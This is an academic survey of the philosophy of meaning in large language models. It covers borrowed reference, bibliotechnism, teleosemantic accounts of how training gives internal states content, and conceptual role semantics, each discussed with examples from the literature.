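Names shared by several people are harder for this view to explain. Suppose the training text describes two chemists called Anna Berg, and a model writes a paragraph that credits a single Anna Berg with the work of both. A human writer who had heard of only one of them would be referring to that one. The model learned from texts about both, and its design doesn't determine which of those texts it is continuing. The rest of a conversation usually makes clear which person a name refers to, but this paragraph mixes the two up. Gareth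 Evans's theory, on which a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it, might do better. Koch shows how to adapt it by treating statistics about the words that occur near a name as the model's information. The name then refers to the dominant source of the information that the human writers associated with it. If neither chemist was dominant, the name may have no definite referent in that paragraph.

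*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) drops the requirement of an intention, as its title indicates. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp distinguishes two sources of meaning. On a "subjectivist" account, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a "consumerist" account, they get it from the language itself, whatever the user believes or intends. Pepp holds that human words get their meaning from both sources, and a model's words only from the language. This would explain the aardvark without Kripke's condition, because the man's intention gives "Napoleon" a new use, and without that intention the name would have kept its English meaning. But Pepp's account must also explain what counts as using English. Putnam's ant traces an English sentence in the sand without using English, so the account needs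 some connection with the language that the model has and the ant lacks.

Emma Borg (2025) appeals to deference to the linguistic community, the relation that lets Putnam talk about elms even though he cannot tell them from beeches. Putnam presumably defers partly by being willing to accept correction from a botanist. If deference requires such an attitude, a system without attitudes cannot defer, and *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects the suggestion that deference can replace the missing intentions. If deferring only means that one's use of a word follows the community's, models do defer, but then Borg's answer is close to Koch's.

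Koch's answer is the most useful of the three because it identifies a mechanism that can be present or absent. But in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green considers Koch's reliance on the causal theory needlessly controversial. Green proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do in speaking. Koch has defended the causal theory in reply.

### Water and oxygen

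Ostertag argues against Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history does not explain why it refers to one thing rather than another. His example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, his untreated syphilis explains why he became ill and they did not, but it would not explain why he became ill when another patient with untreated syphilis did not.

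People on Earth have always used "water" around H2O and never around XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ. But wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen, so the same history cannot explain why "water" does not refer to oxygen. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists would help, because chemists do not call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also call impure drinking water "water", and in the laboratory what they mean by the word depends on the experiment. The rest of us would have to defer to some of their uses and not to others. It is hard to see how we could do that without relevant beliefs and the ability to tell substances apart, and Mandelkern and Linzen wanted reference to depend on neither.

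The objection refutes the claim that history alone makes a word refer. It is weaker against the claim that models borrow reference, because people had settled what "water" referred to before any model learned the word. They could do this by intending to name the liquid and not one of its ingredients. A borrower only has to continue the existing use. Luke, for example, does not have to establish that "Peano" names a man rather than the man's beard. Koch, Pepp and Borg try to determine whether a model does continue the existing use. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but doubts that either condition holds.

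### Joining a language that already exists

Much of the disagreement about intentions comes from treating words as if they were thoughts. Grindrod distinguishes a mental metasemantics, which explains how mental states get their content, from a linguistic metasemantics, which explains how words and sentences get theirs. Grindrod finds it implausible that language models are sources of mental content. But their outputs are words, and words depend on a language that already exists. A newcomer to a language does not have to create the connection between the name "Shakespeare" and the person. Grindrod therefore applies two theories of linguistic meaning to language models.

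One is a later theory by Evans, which divides the people who use a name into producers and consumers. Producers know the bearer, can recognise him, and bring new information about him into the practice of using the name. Consumers only pass on and use what they have heard, and they refer to the person whom the producers know. Someone who has only read about a politician in another country is a consumer of that politician's name. Grindrod takes a middle position, concluding that a language model can use names meaningfully but cannot act as a producer.

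The other theory is Millikan's, which applies the teleosemantic idea of function to words as well as to states inside an animal, such as the frog's signal for flies. People keep reproducing a word because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, and the word's function is whatever effect has led them to keep reproducing it. A new use of a name belongs to the same line of copies as the earlier uses and can have their function even if whoever produced it intended nothing. On this theory, the function belongs to the word, so nothing inside the network needs a function of its own.

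The ant's sentence is not copied from anything, so Millikan's theory can explain why it is meaningless. The parrot is a harder case because it learned its sounds from people. One could say that the sounds keep their meaning, as they would on a recording, although the parrot does not use them to say anything. A sceptic may respond that a chatbot is also just a recording, even though it produces sentences nobody has recorded.

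### Photocopies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald examine that possibility under the name *bibliotechnism*. Bibliotechnism holds that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik developed the general idea. If it is correct, the text that models produce can have only derived meaning. New sentences then seem to be a problem, because there is no original from which they could derive their meaning.

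Suppose the wind carries a page from a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy the page. It refers to him because the copy has the right kind of causal connection to words that a person wrote to refer to him.

The simplest statistical language model picks single words at random from its training text and prints them in a row. Lederman and Mahowald regard each word as a copy that keeps the original's meaning. But if the model happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words in that order.

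They compare this with a program that takes a sentence somebody has written and replaces any name in it with another. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is meaningful, though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The program keeps the original's structure, so the new sentence inherits the way its words fit together as well as the words.

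New text can therefore have derived meaning if the process that produces it is causally sensitive to the right feature of the training text. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough two-part test for this sensitivity. If the training text has the feature, the output should reliably have it too, and if the training text lacks the feature, the output should also lack it. They suggest that the feature is *intelligibility*, which a string has if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Grammaticality is not enough, because a sentence about serving fighter hair into the blackmail is grammatical but means nothing. Modern models pass both parts of the test, since they nearly always write intelligible text and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. Their false statements don't count against them, because people can understand a false statement.

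This is a good answer to the sceptic's comparison with a recording, but intelligibility does not always determine which meaning a sentence has. If a person writes "She waited by the bank", whether "bank" means a river bank or a building depends on what they had in mind. When a model writes it, the surrounding text usually makes the meaning clear. If it doesn't, nothing else in bibliotechnism could determine the meaning, and we may have to say that the sentence has no single one.

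### Word counts and the makers' intentions

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that chatbots produce meaningful sentences but denies that causal chains connect the names they use with the training text. Wheeler thinks Koch misunderstands what training does with that text. Someone could find out how often "and" occurs in philosophy books by counting it in the works of Kant and A. J. Ayer, and what Kant and Ayer meant would not affect the count. Wheeler argues that a language model likewise uses human writing only as data about which words follow which.

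Wheeler supports this description with answers from ChatGPT, while acknowledging that the chatbot cannot introspect. The description fits pretraining fairly well, but it does not show that the chain is broken. A photocopier responds only to dark and light areas on a page, and the names it copies still refer. In one of the answers Wheeler prints, ChatGPT even says that the community's use of the name "Botticelli" shaped the vector for it.

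Wheeler himself thinks the meaning comes from the designers' intentions. A thermostat displays a true statement about the temperature because its makers designed it to, and the designers of ChatGPT intended it to give true and relevant answers. Wheeler thinks the text that people wrote also matters, because an exact copy of ChatGPT that came into existence by accident, without training on human writing, would not state truths.

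This account has trouble with names. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats a name more or less as a set of descriptions and works out who best fits them. Kripke imagined a case in which Schmidt, not Gödel, had proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If Wheeler is right, a model trained on our books would in that case refer to Schmidt when it wrote "Gödel", while the books referred to Gödel. Even a sentence about Gödel that the model copied word for word from a textbook would be about Schmidt.

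### Naming part of a drawing

Names that did not come from the training text raise what Lederman and Mahowald call the *novel reference problem*, and the designers' intentions may be more useful here. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person and state true facts about them under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him. One could still count this as borrowed reference, since the model had learned about Robespierre under his usual name.

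Their other example rules out that explanation. A model makes a picture out of text characters, invents names for its parts and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a house from slashes and dashes, calls the chimney "Orvo" and the attic window "Plim", and writes that Orvo is to the left of Plim. No causal chain in the training text leads to this chimney, because it did not exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald do not report running this task, but current models can easily make such drawings.

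A bibliotechnist has to find some human source for the meaning of "Orvo". Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates besides the training text, and object to each:

- **The people who gave feedback in post-training.** Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that this feedback is critical to the meaning of a model's text. But a base model, which has received no such feedback, could probably complete the task well enough for its new names to have an equal claim to meaning.
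- **The makers.** They may have intended in general that the model's words should mean something, as the maker of a thermometer intends that every reading should indicate a temperature. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to calculate how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the name referred in one case and not in the other.
- **The user.** The person who asked for the drawing may intend "Orvo" to refer to whatever the model's description fits. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
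- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising candidate, and it resembles Cappelen and Dever's principle that the right interpretation is the one from which people learn most. But imagine that frogs had evolved to make a noise like the English word "rain" only on nights before it rained. People could learn about the weather from the noise, but it would not be an English word.

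The objections about the makers and the user rely on judgements about unusual cases. Someone can be unsure whether a new name refers to anything when a chatbot produces it in response to a random prompt, and still hold that the user's intention gives "Orvo" its reference in ordinary conversations.

Another solution requires fewer intentions. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, as Leverrier could have done for Neptune. When the model writes that Orvo is the chimney of the house above, the borrowed words "chimney" and "house" pick out one part of the drawing, and the new name gets its reference from them. This fits bibliotechnism well, although the standard theory holds that whoever introduces a name must intend to name something.

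An intention might still matter when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the house has two attic windows, and the model introduces Plim as the left-hand one but then says things that are true only of the right-hand one. We would ask a person which window they had in mind. If Plim is whatever fits the first description, the model's later statements are about the left-hand window and are false. To say that the model meant the right-hand window and only misdescribed it at the start, we would need something in the model that had kept track of that window all along.

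On Evans's theory, a language model looks more like a producer than a consumer in this unusual case. The usual reason to deny that models can be producers is that they have no direct contact with the things they name. But this drawing consists of characters, which a model receives as input, so it can check the drawing and add new information about Orvo.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem would disappear if models had beliefs and intentions, because a model could then name a chimney as a person does. They regard novel reference as some evidence that models have such attitudes in the interpretationist sense, in which a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy with the opposite response, that invented names such as "Orvo" mean nothing even though most of a model's text has derived meaning. That response is hard to accept, because anyone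 can look at the drawing and see whether Orvo is to the left of Plim. But novel reference is weak evidence for attitudes if borrowed descriptions can explain how the new names refer, as they can in straightforward cases.

### Beyond names

The argument extends to many general terms, since people pass on words such as "gold" the way they pass on names. Koch draws on work by Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger to include social kinds, so that models can also borrow words such as "money" and "point guard". Words such as "if" and "very" do not name a kind of thing. A model may use them correctly because people do, but tracing them back to a referent cannot explain their meaning.

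The view fits internal states much less well. When a model processes "Shakespeare", its layers turn the word into vectors, and no writer has ever used those vectors to refer to anyone. A vector might share the word's reference to the poet, or it might equally be about the word itself. The causal chain doesn't settle which, because it runs through the word to the poet and so connects the vector with both. In SmartCredit, the unit that outputs 13,483 when it processes Lucie's records may carry information about her late payments, but there is no corresponding word, and the unit has not borrowed this content from anyone.

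## The view that training gives internal states their content

Borrowed reference cannot settle whether a vector in a language model is about Shakespeare or about the word "Shakespeare", because no writer used the vector to refer to anything. Teleosemantics, which explains how a frog can be wrong about a fly, may be able to settle it. On this theory, the vector and the unit in SmartCredit that outputs 13,483 for Lucie are each about whatever training shaped them to carry information about.

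### Information, use and function

A state with content has to carry information about something. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and neurons in an early visual area of the brain carry information about edges because edges usually activate them. Carrying information isn't enough, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age and nobody thinks they have content. The system must also use the state for the information it carries, as the brain uses signals about edges to find food. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which many writers on AI draw on, Nicholas Shea calls this exploiting the information.

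The state must also have the function of carrying this information, in the same historical sense as the frog's fly signal. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because only pumping kept past animals alive.

Like the frog's signal, such a state can be wrong. In the drawing known as Kanizsa's triangle, people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew, and neurons whose function is to signal edges fire where there is no edge.

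Teleosemanticists disagree about what in this account determines a state's content. Ruth Millikan focuses on the *consumer*, the animal or mechanism that responds to a signal. David Papineau explains her idea in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Running into trees helps the monkeys survive if there is a leopard, looking up helps if there is an eagle, and looking down helps if there is a snake, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake. Fred Dretske gave more weight to the information a state carries, and to what an individual learns. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone. A state in its brain comes to control the pressing because that state occurs when the tone sounds, and so it acquires the function of indicating the tone. Shea counts learning from feedback, as well as natural selection,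 as a source of functions.

### Adjusting weights as a kind of selection

In a neural network, gradient descent plays the role of natural selection. This algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose a unit in SmartCredit happens to respond a little more strongly to applicants with late payments. If this helps bring the scores closer to the assessors', the algorithm strengthens the connections through which later layers use the unit. After many such steps, the unit responds strongly to late payments because carrying that information reduced the error.

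Unlike evolution, this process doesn't need a population of rival networks, because the algorithm repeatedly revises a single one. It is closer to the rat's learning, and anyone who accepts that learning can create functions has little reason to exclude it. But a unit can also correlate with something by accident, or as a side effect of what training favoured, as the heart's noise is a side effect of pumping blood. Establishing a unit's content therefore requires both a correlation and evidence that carrying the information helped the network during training.

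### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to other strings of characters, never to the things the characters stand for.

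Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a similar problem arises for them. It is whether the internal states and outputs of a model trained only on text can be about anything outside text, whatever readers take them to mean. They leave aside whether the model understands anything. They also distinguish five things that people call grounding:

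- **Referential grounding** connects a representation with what it is about, such as a representation of dogs with actual dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it with representations of sights, sounds or movements, such as a representation of football with that of kicking a ball. Harnad proposed this as his solution.
- **Relational grounding** connects a word with other words, as "bachelor" is connected with "unmarried" and "male".
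- **Communicative grounding** is the work that people in a conversation do to make sure that they mean the same thing.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words with a store of facts, such as the medical rules that the program MYCIN searched to diagnose blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding solves the problem, because a stored image of a dog or a database entry needs a connection to dogs just as much as the word "dog" does. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

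Referential grounding requires both information and selection. The information requirement is easily met, because people write about the world and their writing carries information about it. The model gets this information second-hand, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people also get their information about enriched uranium second-hand.

It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of carrying this information. Patrick Butlin raised the difficulty in 2021. If training rewards only correct predictions of text, it seems to select states for carrying information about text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls such contents "shallow" because they are only about language. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about a much simpler system,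 an algorithm that computes a vector for each word. Mallory finds that these vectors describe the contexts in which the words appear.

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by distinguishing a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function, predicting the next token, concerns only language. But predicting tokens may serve an ultimate function, such as describing the world correctly, much as a heart's contractions serve to move blood. They give two arguments that training can produce ultimate functions of this kind.

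### Training for accuracy

One argument is about post-training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the more accurate one. An algorithm then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, which strengthens states that help to produce true answers. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states behind it acquire the function of carrying information about uranium. The model may still make false statements, but these count as failures to do what training selected its states for. The two authors also think training for helpfulness has a similar effect. Advice on mending a tap, for example, is helpful only if it works on the tap.

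Grindrod objects that fine-tuning of this kind is marginal. Models are impressive mainly because of pretraining, so Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content has little to do with being impressive. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without them.

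That answers the objection as Grindrod states it, but post-training probably uses many states that pretraining built. A teleosemanticist then has to say that a state can acquire a new function when post-training keeps it for a new reason. This is plausible, since biologists also explain some traits by what has maintained them recently, even if those traits originally did something else. But only states that affected the answers judged in post-training would gain new functions this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly restrict their claim to the subjects for which training emphasised accuracy.

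### Predicting text in narrow domains

A more tentative argument is that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough to give internal states their content. The same situation can be described in many ways. A model could memorise these descriptions one by one, or it could form a state that corresponds to the situation and use it to predict many of them. Forming such a state usually takes fewer resources, so training should favour it.

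The argument works best for board games. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so keeping track of the board helps a model that learns to predict moves from written records of games. Experiments with the game Othello suggest that a model can do this. Most writing is far less orderly than games, which have explicit rules and a fixed set of pieces and squares, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce functions like tracking the board only in limited domains.

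They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, a model received a few colour words with the three numbers that specify each colour on a screen, and had to give the numbers for other words. Its success depended on how the colours are related. But one could also describe the task as learning how people match words with numbers, so the experiment does not rule out Butlin's reading.

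### Why a camera or a body is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. A model needs neither if training on text for accuracy can give its states the right functions. Adding one is not enough, because a new source of input does not by itself change what training selected the states for.

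CLIP, a model from 2021, was trained to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training selected for states about the things in the pictures, since success consisted only in making the match. Their doubt seems too strong given their argument about pretraining. The possible photographs and captions of dogs are endless, so a state that responds to dogs should be an efficient way to match them, just as a state that tracks the board is an efficient way to predict moves.

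Their argument that a body is not enough to give a system's states content is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps for a robot. Engineers did not train the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states kept the functions they already had. But engineers train newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, on images, language and movements together. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training selects some of these systems' states because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

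### When most documents are wrong

Training on text raises a problem when the text is wrong. Suppose a bridge opened in 1921, but an early guidebook gave the year as 1911 and most later writers copied the mistake. Suppose also that 1,000 documents in the training text give the year, 900 as 1911 and 100 as 1921. The model's error on each document, called its loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the year in that document.

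A model that follows what people write gives 1911 a probability of 0.9 and 1921 a probability of 0.1. Its average loss is

0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

A model that follows the facts might give 1921 a probability of 0.9 and 1911 a probability of 0.1. Its average loss is

0.9 × (−ln 0.1) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.9) ≈ 2.08.

Training therefore pushes the model towards the mistake. If the model can't tell the documents apart, no other probabilities would give it a lower loss than 0.33.

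The model can do better if the 100 correct documents are all engineers' reports and it learns to recognise them. It can then predict 1921 in the reports and 1911 everywhere else, with a loss close to zero. Such a model carries information about the true year. But training would have favoured the same predictions if the bridge had opened in 1911 and the engineers had been wrong, so training has selected for information about what each kind of writer says.

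The true year may leave other traces in the text. Suppose newspapers from 1915 describe crowds waiting for the ferry, because there was no bridge yet. The reporters were not stating when the bridge opened, but a state that carried the true year would help to predict what they wrote. Training could then favour such a state alongside one that tracks the popular mistake. The argument from pretraining is most plausible when a fact leaves such traces. An obscure bridge probably leaves too few, but the location of Paris affects a vast number of sentences.

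Post-training may not correct the mistake. If 90 out of 100 judges have read the guidebook and rely on memory, they will prefer "1911" even though they were told to reward the truth. They will prefer "1921" if they check the town's archive. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that language models have access to truths only through the people who supply data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

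### Facts, beliefs and automatic checks

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the requirement of a selection history to argue that the states of pretrained models represent how often words appear together (co-occurrence statistics). It argues that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of outputs. The paper adds that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can be competent in dealing with the world without having states directed at it.

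Someone who thinks models represent the world can reply that people's beliefs are connected with facts. Most people who say that Paris is in France believe it because Paris is in France. They can also point out that flies affect a frog's brain only through images on its retina, yet most teleosemanticists do not conclude that the brain state is about retinal images. Millikan's reason is that food, not an image of food, kept the frog's ancestors alive.

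The comparison with the frog also shows why the challenge is serious. An image without a fly never fed a frog, but a model can earn reward because its judges hold a false belief. If they wrongly believe that the bridge opened in 1911, a model that says so is rewarded, and their belief explains the reward better than the actual opening date does. A teleosemanticist who applies Millikan's reasoning consistently should therefore accept the paper's conclusion for answers that people judge from memory, though the conclusion is weaker for answers that they check against the world.

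Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, by running a program the model has written or confirming that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. If a model wrote a program that sorted the test lists correctly, it would get its reward even if all the engineers had expected the program to fail. A state that helped because it carried information about what the program does would have been selected for carrying that information, not for tracking anyone's opinion. The conclusion about human beliefs therefore does not apply to this kind of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière's discussion of robots supports the same answer, since a robot's success also depends on what happens rather than on what a judge thinks.

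Automatic checks also have limits. People write the tests, and if the tests contain only short lists, training will favour programs that sort short lists, whether or not they can sort long ones. The states may then track what passes the tests instead of what sorts lists. A proof checker makes this less likely, although people still choose what the model should prove. The checks also cover only some subjects. Selecting a state for its use in proofs does not make it about Shakespeare or Lucie.

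### Whether borrowed standards count

Even if the judges were always right, some critics would deny that their approval could give a network's states content. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics succeeds with animals such as frogs but fails with language models. A frog whose signal misfires goes hungry, so the frog itself suffers from the error. A language model, by contrast, learns to produce acceptable language. Judges do apply standards such as factual accuracy, but the model's connection with the world merely derives from theirs.

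A sniffer dog's handler rewards it for finding explosives, which matter to the handler but not to the dog. This training still seems able to give the dog a state whose function is to signal explosives, or at least their smell. So the standard can come from someone else. Cojocariu could answer that the dog already has its own needs and senses, and smells the explosives itself, whereas a language model receives only text.

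Cojocariu makes a similar point about causes. A fly activates the frog's detector, and the activity stops when the fly is gone. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's states. Cojocariu calls this causal ancestry and denies that it amounts to causal coupling. He illustrates the difference with imagined settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a deadly vacuum, but the model still outputs suggestions to step outside for fresh air.

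The model's advice would be terrible because the model is wrong about its surroundings. The example therefore shows that the model is out of date, not that its states lack content. A confused settler who had just woken up might give the same advice, and the model might stop giving it if its prompt stated its location. Also, if thoughts required the kind of coupling the frog has, people could hardly think about ancient cities or about Peano.

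Cojocariu's objection rests on the broader view that organisms achieve grounding in experience. He follows Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that minds without language are directed at the world but have no content. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2021) defends teleosemantics against Hutto and Myin. If grounding requires experience, neither training on text nor a proof checker can provide it. But the claim that content requires experience needs support beyond the differences between frogs and language models.

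### Swampman, copied networks and lucky ones

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but no evolution or learning has shaped him. Teleosemantics implies that his states have no functions, and so his thoughts are about nothing, which many people find hard to believe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the case against theories that base content on evolutionary history alone, and points out that functions can have other sources. Counting learning as a source helps with trained networks, but not with Swampman, who has not learned anything yet.

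Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language-model version of the Swampman case. Engineers set a new network's weights at random before training it, and by chance they exactly match those of a fully trained model. The new network would give the same answers as the trained one, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would have no content, because nothing in its history makes some of its answers successes and others failures. A little training would start to give its states content.

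They also consider a network that has only been pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also been post-trained. In their view, the network's states have whatever content pretraining can provide but lack the content that post-training gave the other model.

When a company copies a trained model onto thousands of machines, by contrast, each copy has its weights because training produced them in the original. The copies can therefore inherit the original's functions, much as a newborn animal's heart has a function before it has helped the animal survive.

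The verdict on the random network is awkward for researchers who use content to explain what models do, because examining or altering the activations of either network would give the same results, yet only one network would have states with content. A teleosemanticist can answer that content also determines which outputs are errors, and that which outputs are errors may depend on history, just as what the two Oscars mean by "water" depends on their surroundings.

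*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids the problem by basing functions on what people design, deploy or use a system for. A part of the system has a function if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows how. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because the plates helped the concrete serve the Romans' purpose.

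On this account, the random network's states can have content once people use it to answer questions. The account also clearly implies, in the bridge example, that if people use a model to get true answers, a state that leads it to say "1911" fails to perform its function, even if training rewarded it. But the model's content then depends on what people want from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to show that a model's states are about the world whatever people take them to mean, and relying on designers' and users' purposes gives up some of that independence.

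## The view that meaning comes from role or from interpretation

Theories based on causal chains or training histories explain meaning by connecting a word or an internal state with something outside the system. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a word or concept instead gets its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. According to *interpretationism*, speakers mean and believe whatever the best interpretation of their behaviour assigns to them. Both theories seem to suit language models, which learn how words relate to one another and give answers that make sense to us.

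### Meaning without a referent

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that reference determines meaning, which underlies Bender and Koller's example of the octopus and the coconut. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to its referent. "Perpetual motion machine" has no possible referent, yet people understand the phrase well enough to explain why nobody could build one.

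Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference matters less than it seems even for ordinary objects such as postage stamps. A country could issue stamps of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would still call these things stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" therefore depends on its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". They take a similar example, the equation *f* = *ma*, from Ned Block, who developed conceptual role semantics. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and people can think with it while knowing very little about what a force ultimately is.

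Text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They conclude that we can tell which meanings a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or objective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

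### Holism, truth and the senses

If a concept's meaning is its role in a whole network of concepts, then any change to the network changes every meaning in it. Suppose a model is trained further and learns the opening hours of one museum. On this view, none of its words would mean what they meant before, so the old and new versions could not disagree about anything. Piantadosi and Hill describe a more gradual process, in which chemists who discovered that water is H2O enriched a concept that already had some meaning. One could therefore say that a small change in the network makes only a small change in meaning, and that learning the museum's hours barely alters what the model's words mean. But some connections must matter more than others. Someone who thinks that stamps are ugly and someone who thinks that they are sweets may each differ from us in one belief, yet only the second seems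 to lack the concept of a stamp.

It is also unclear how relations among words could determine what would make a sentence true. North is opposite south, east is opposite west, and the clockwise order is north, east, south, west. Suppose that "north" applied to east, "east" to south, "south" to west and "west" to north. These statements would all still be correct. They would also be correct if each word shifted two or three places instead of one, so the relations fit the world in four ways. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept the general point that several sets of properties can share one structure, which leaves open which set a state represents.

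They also illustrate it with an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave the language model GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few sample answers giving the direction of the 1. When the samples covered only northerly and easterly directions, the model still answered correctly about the south and west. It also succeeded when the experimenters rotated the grids, so that the words no longer matched the usual directions. GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to each other, but it needed the sample answers to match the words to directions on the grid. More text can narrow down the match, since "the sun rises in the east" rules out three of the four possibilities. But this works only if "sun" and "rises" already refer to the right things. Twin Earth raises the same problem for a whole language, because "water" has the same role in both Oscars' thoughts but applies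 to different liquids.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. This view is more plausible, but also weaker, than the claim that reference plays no part in meaning. If reference is part of the meaning of "water", a text-only model either has only some of that meaning or gets the reference from another source, such as the chain of human use. Millière and Buckner note that Block himself questioned whether conceptual role is content or only helps to determine it.

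Block also required concepts to connect what a creature senses with what it does. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even a theory based on inference needs a link from seeing a cat to "this is a cat", and from words to action. A text-only model has neither link. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models such as GPT-4V process pictures and words in a shared space of vectors, using the same basic kind of network. Many current models can also use tools. Block's requirement therefore rules out some language models but not all. It also gives cameras and bodies more importance than Coelho Mollo and Millière do.

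Millière and Buckner's most serious doubt is whether statistical correlations amount to conceptual roles. "Salt" often occurs near "pepper", but nobody infers from the presence of salt that there is pepper. And someone who calls a man a bachelor *ought* to accept that he is unmarried, which is more than expecting the word "unmarried" to come up. Piantadosi and Hill can answer the first point. In their view, a symbol means "and" if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false, and researchers can test whether a network's states do so. Such a test would distinguish inference from association, but it would not explain why a network whose states combined differently would be making a mistake.

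### Combining inference with reference

If conceptual role explains only part of meaning, one can combine it with a theory of reference. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) arrives at such a combination by comparing five existing positions. *Inferential semantics* concerns relations between pieces of text, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, while *referential semantics* concerns what the text is about.

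| Position | Inferential semantics? | Source of referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | None |
| 3 | Yes | Internal structure that matches other representations of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Chains of communication |
| 5 | Yes | Human feedback, so only chatbots have it |
| 6 (Søgaard's own) | Yes | Both internal structure and external causes such as chains of communication |

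Søgaard assigns Piantadosi and Hill to the second position, although they leave some room for reference. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book is an example of the fourth, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold the fifth.

Against the first position, Søgaard argues that a model without inferential semantics would have to memorise every inference it makes. But models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, and they also handle new cases. Søgaard's standard for inferential semantics, however, is only a broad and interpretable map of how concepts relate. A database such as WordNet, which records relations between English words, can meet it. So a sceptic can grant that language models have inferential semantics in this sense and still deny that they mean anything by their words.

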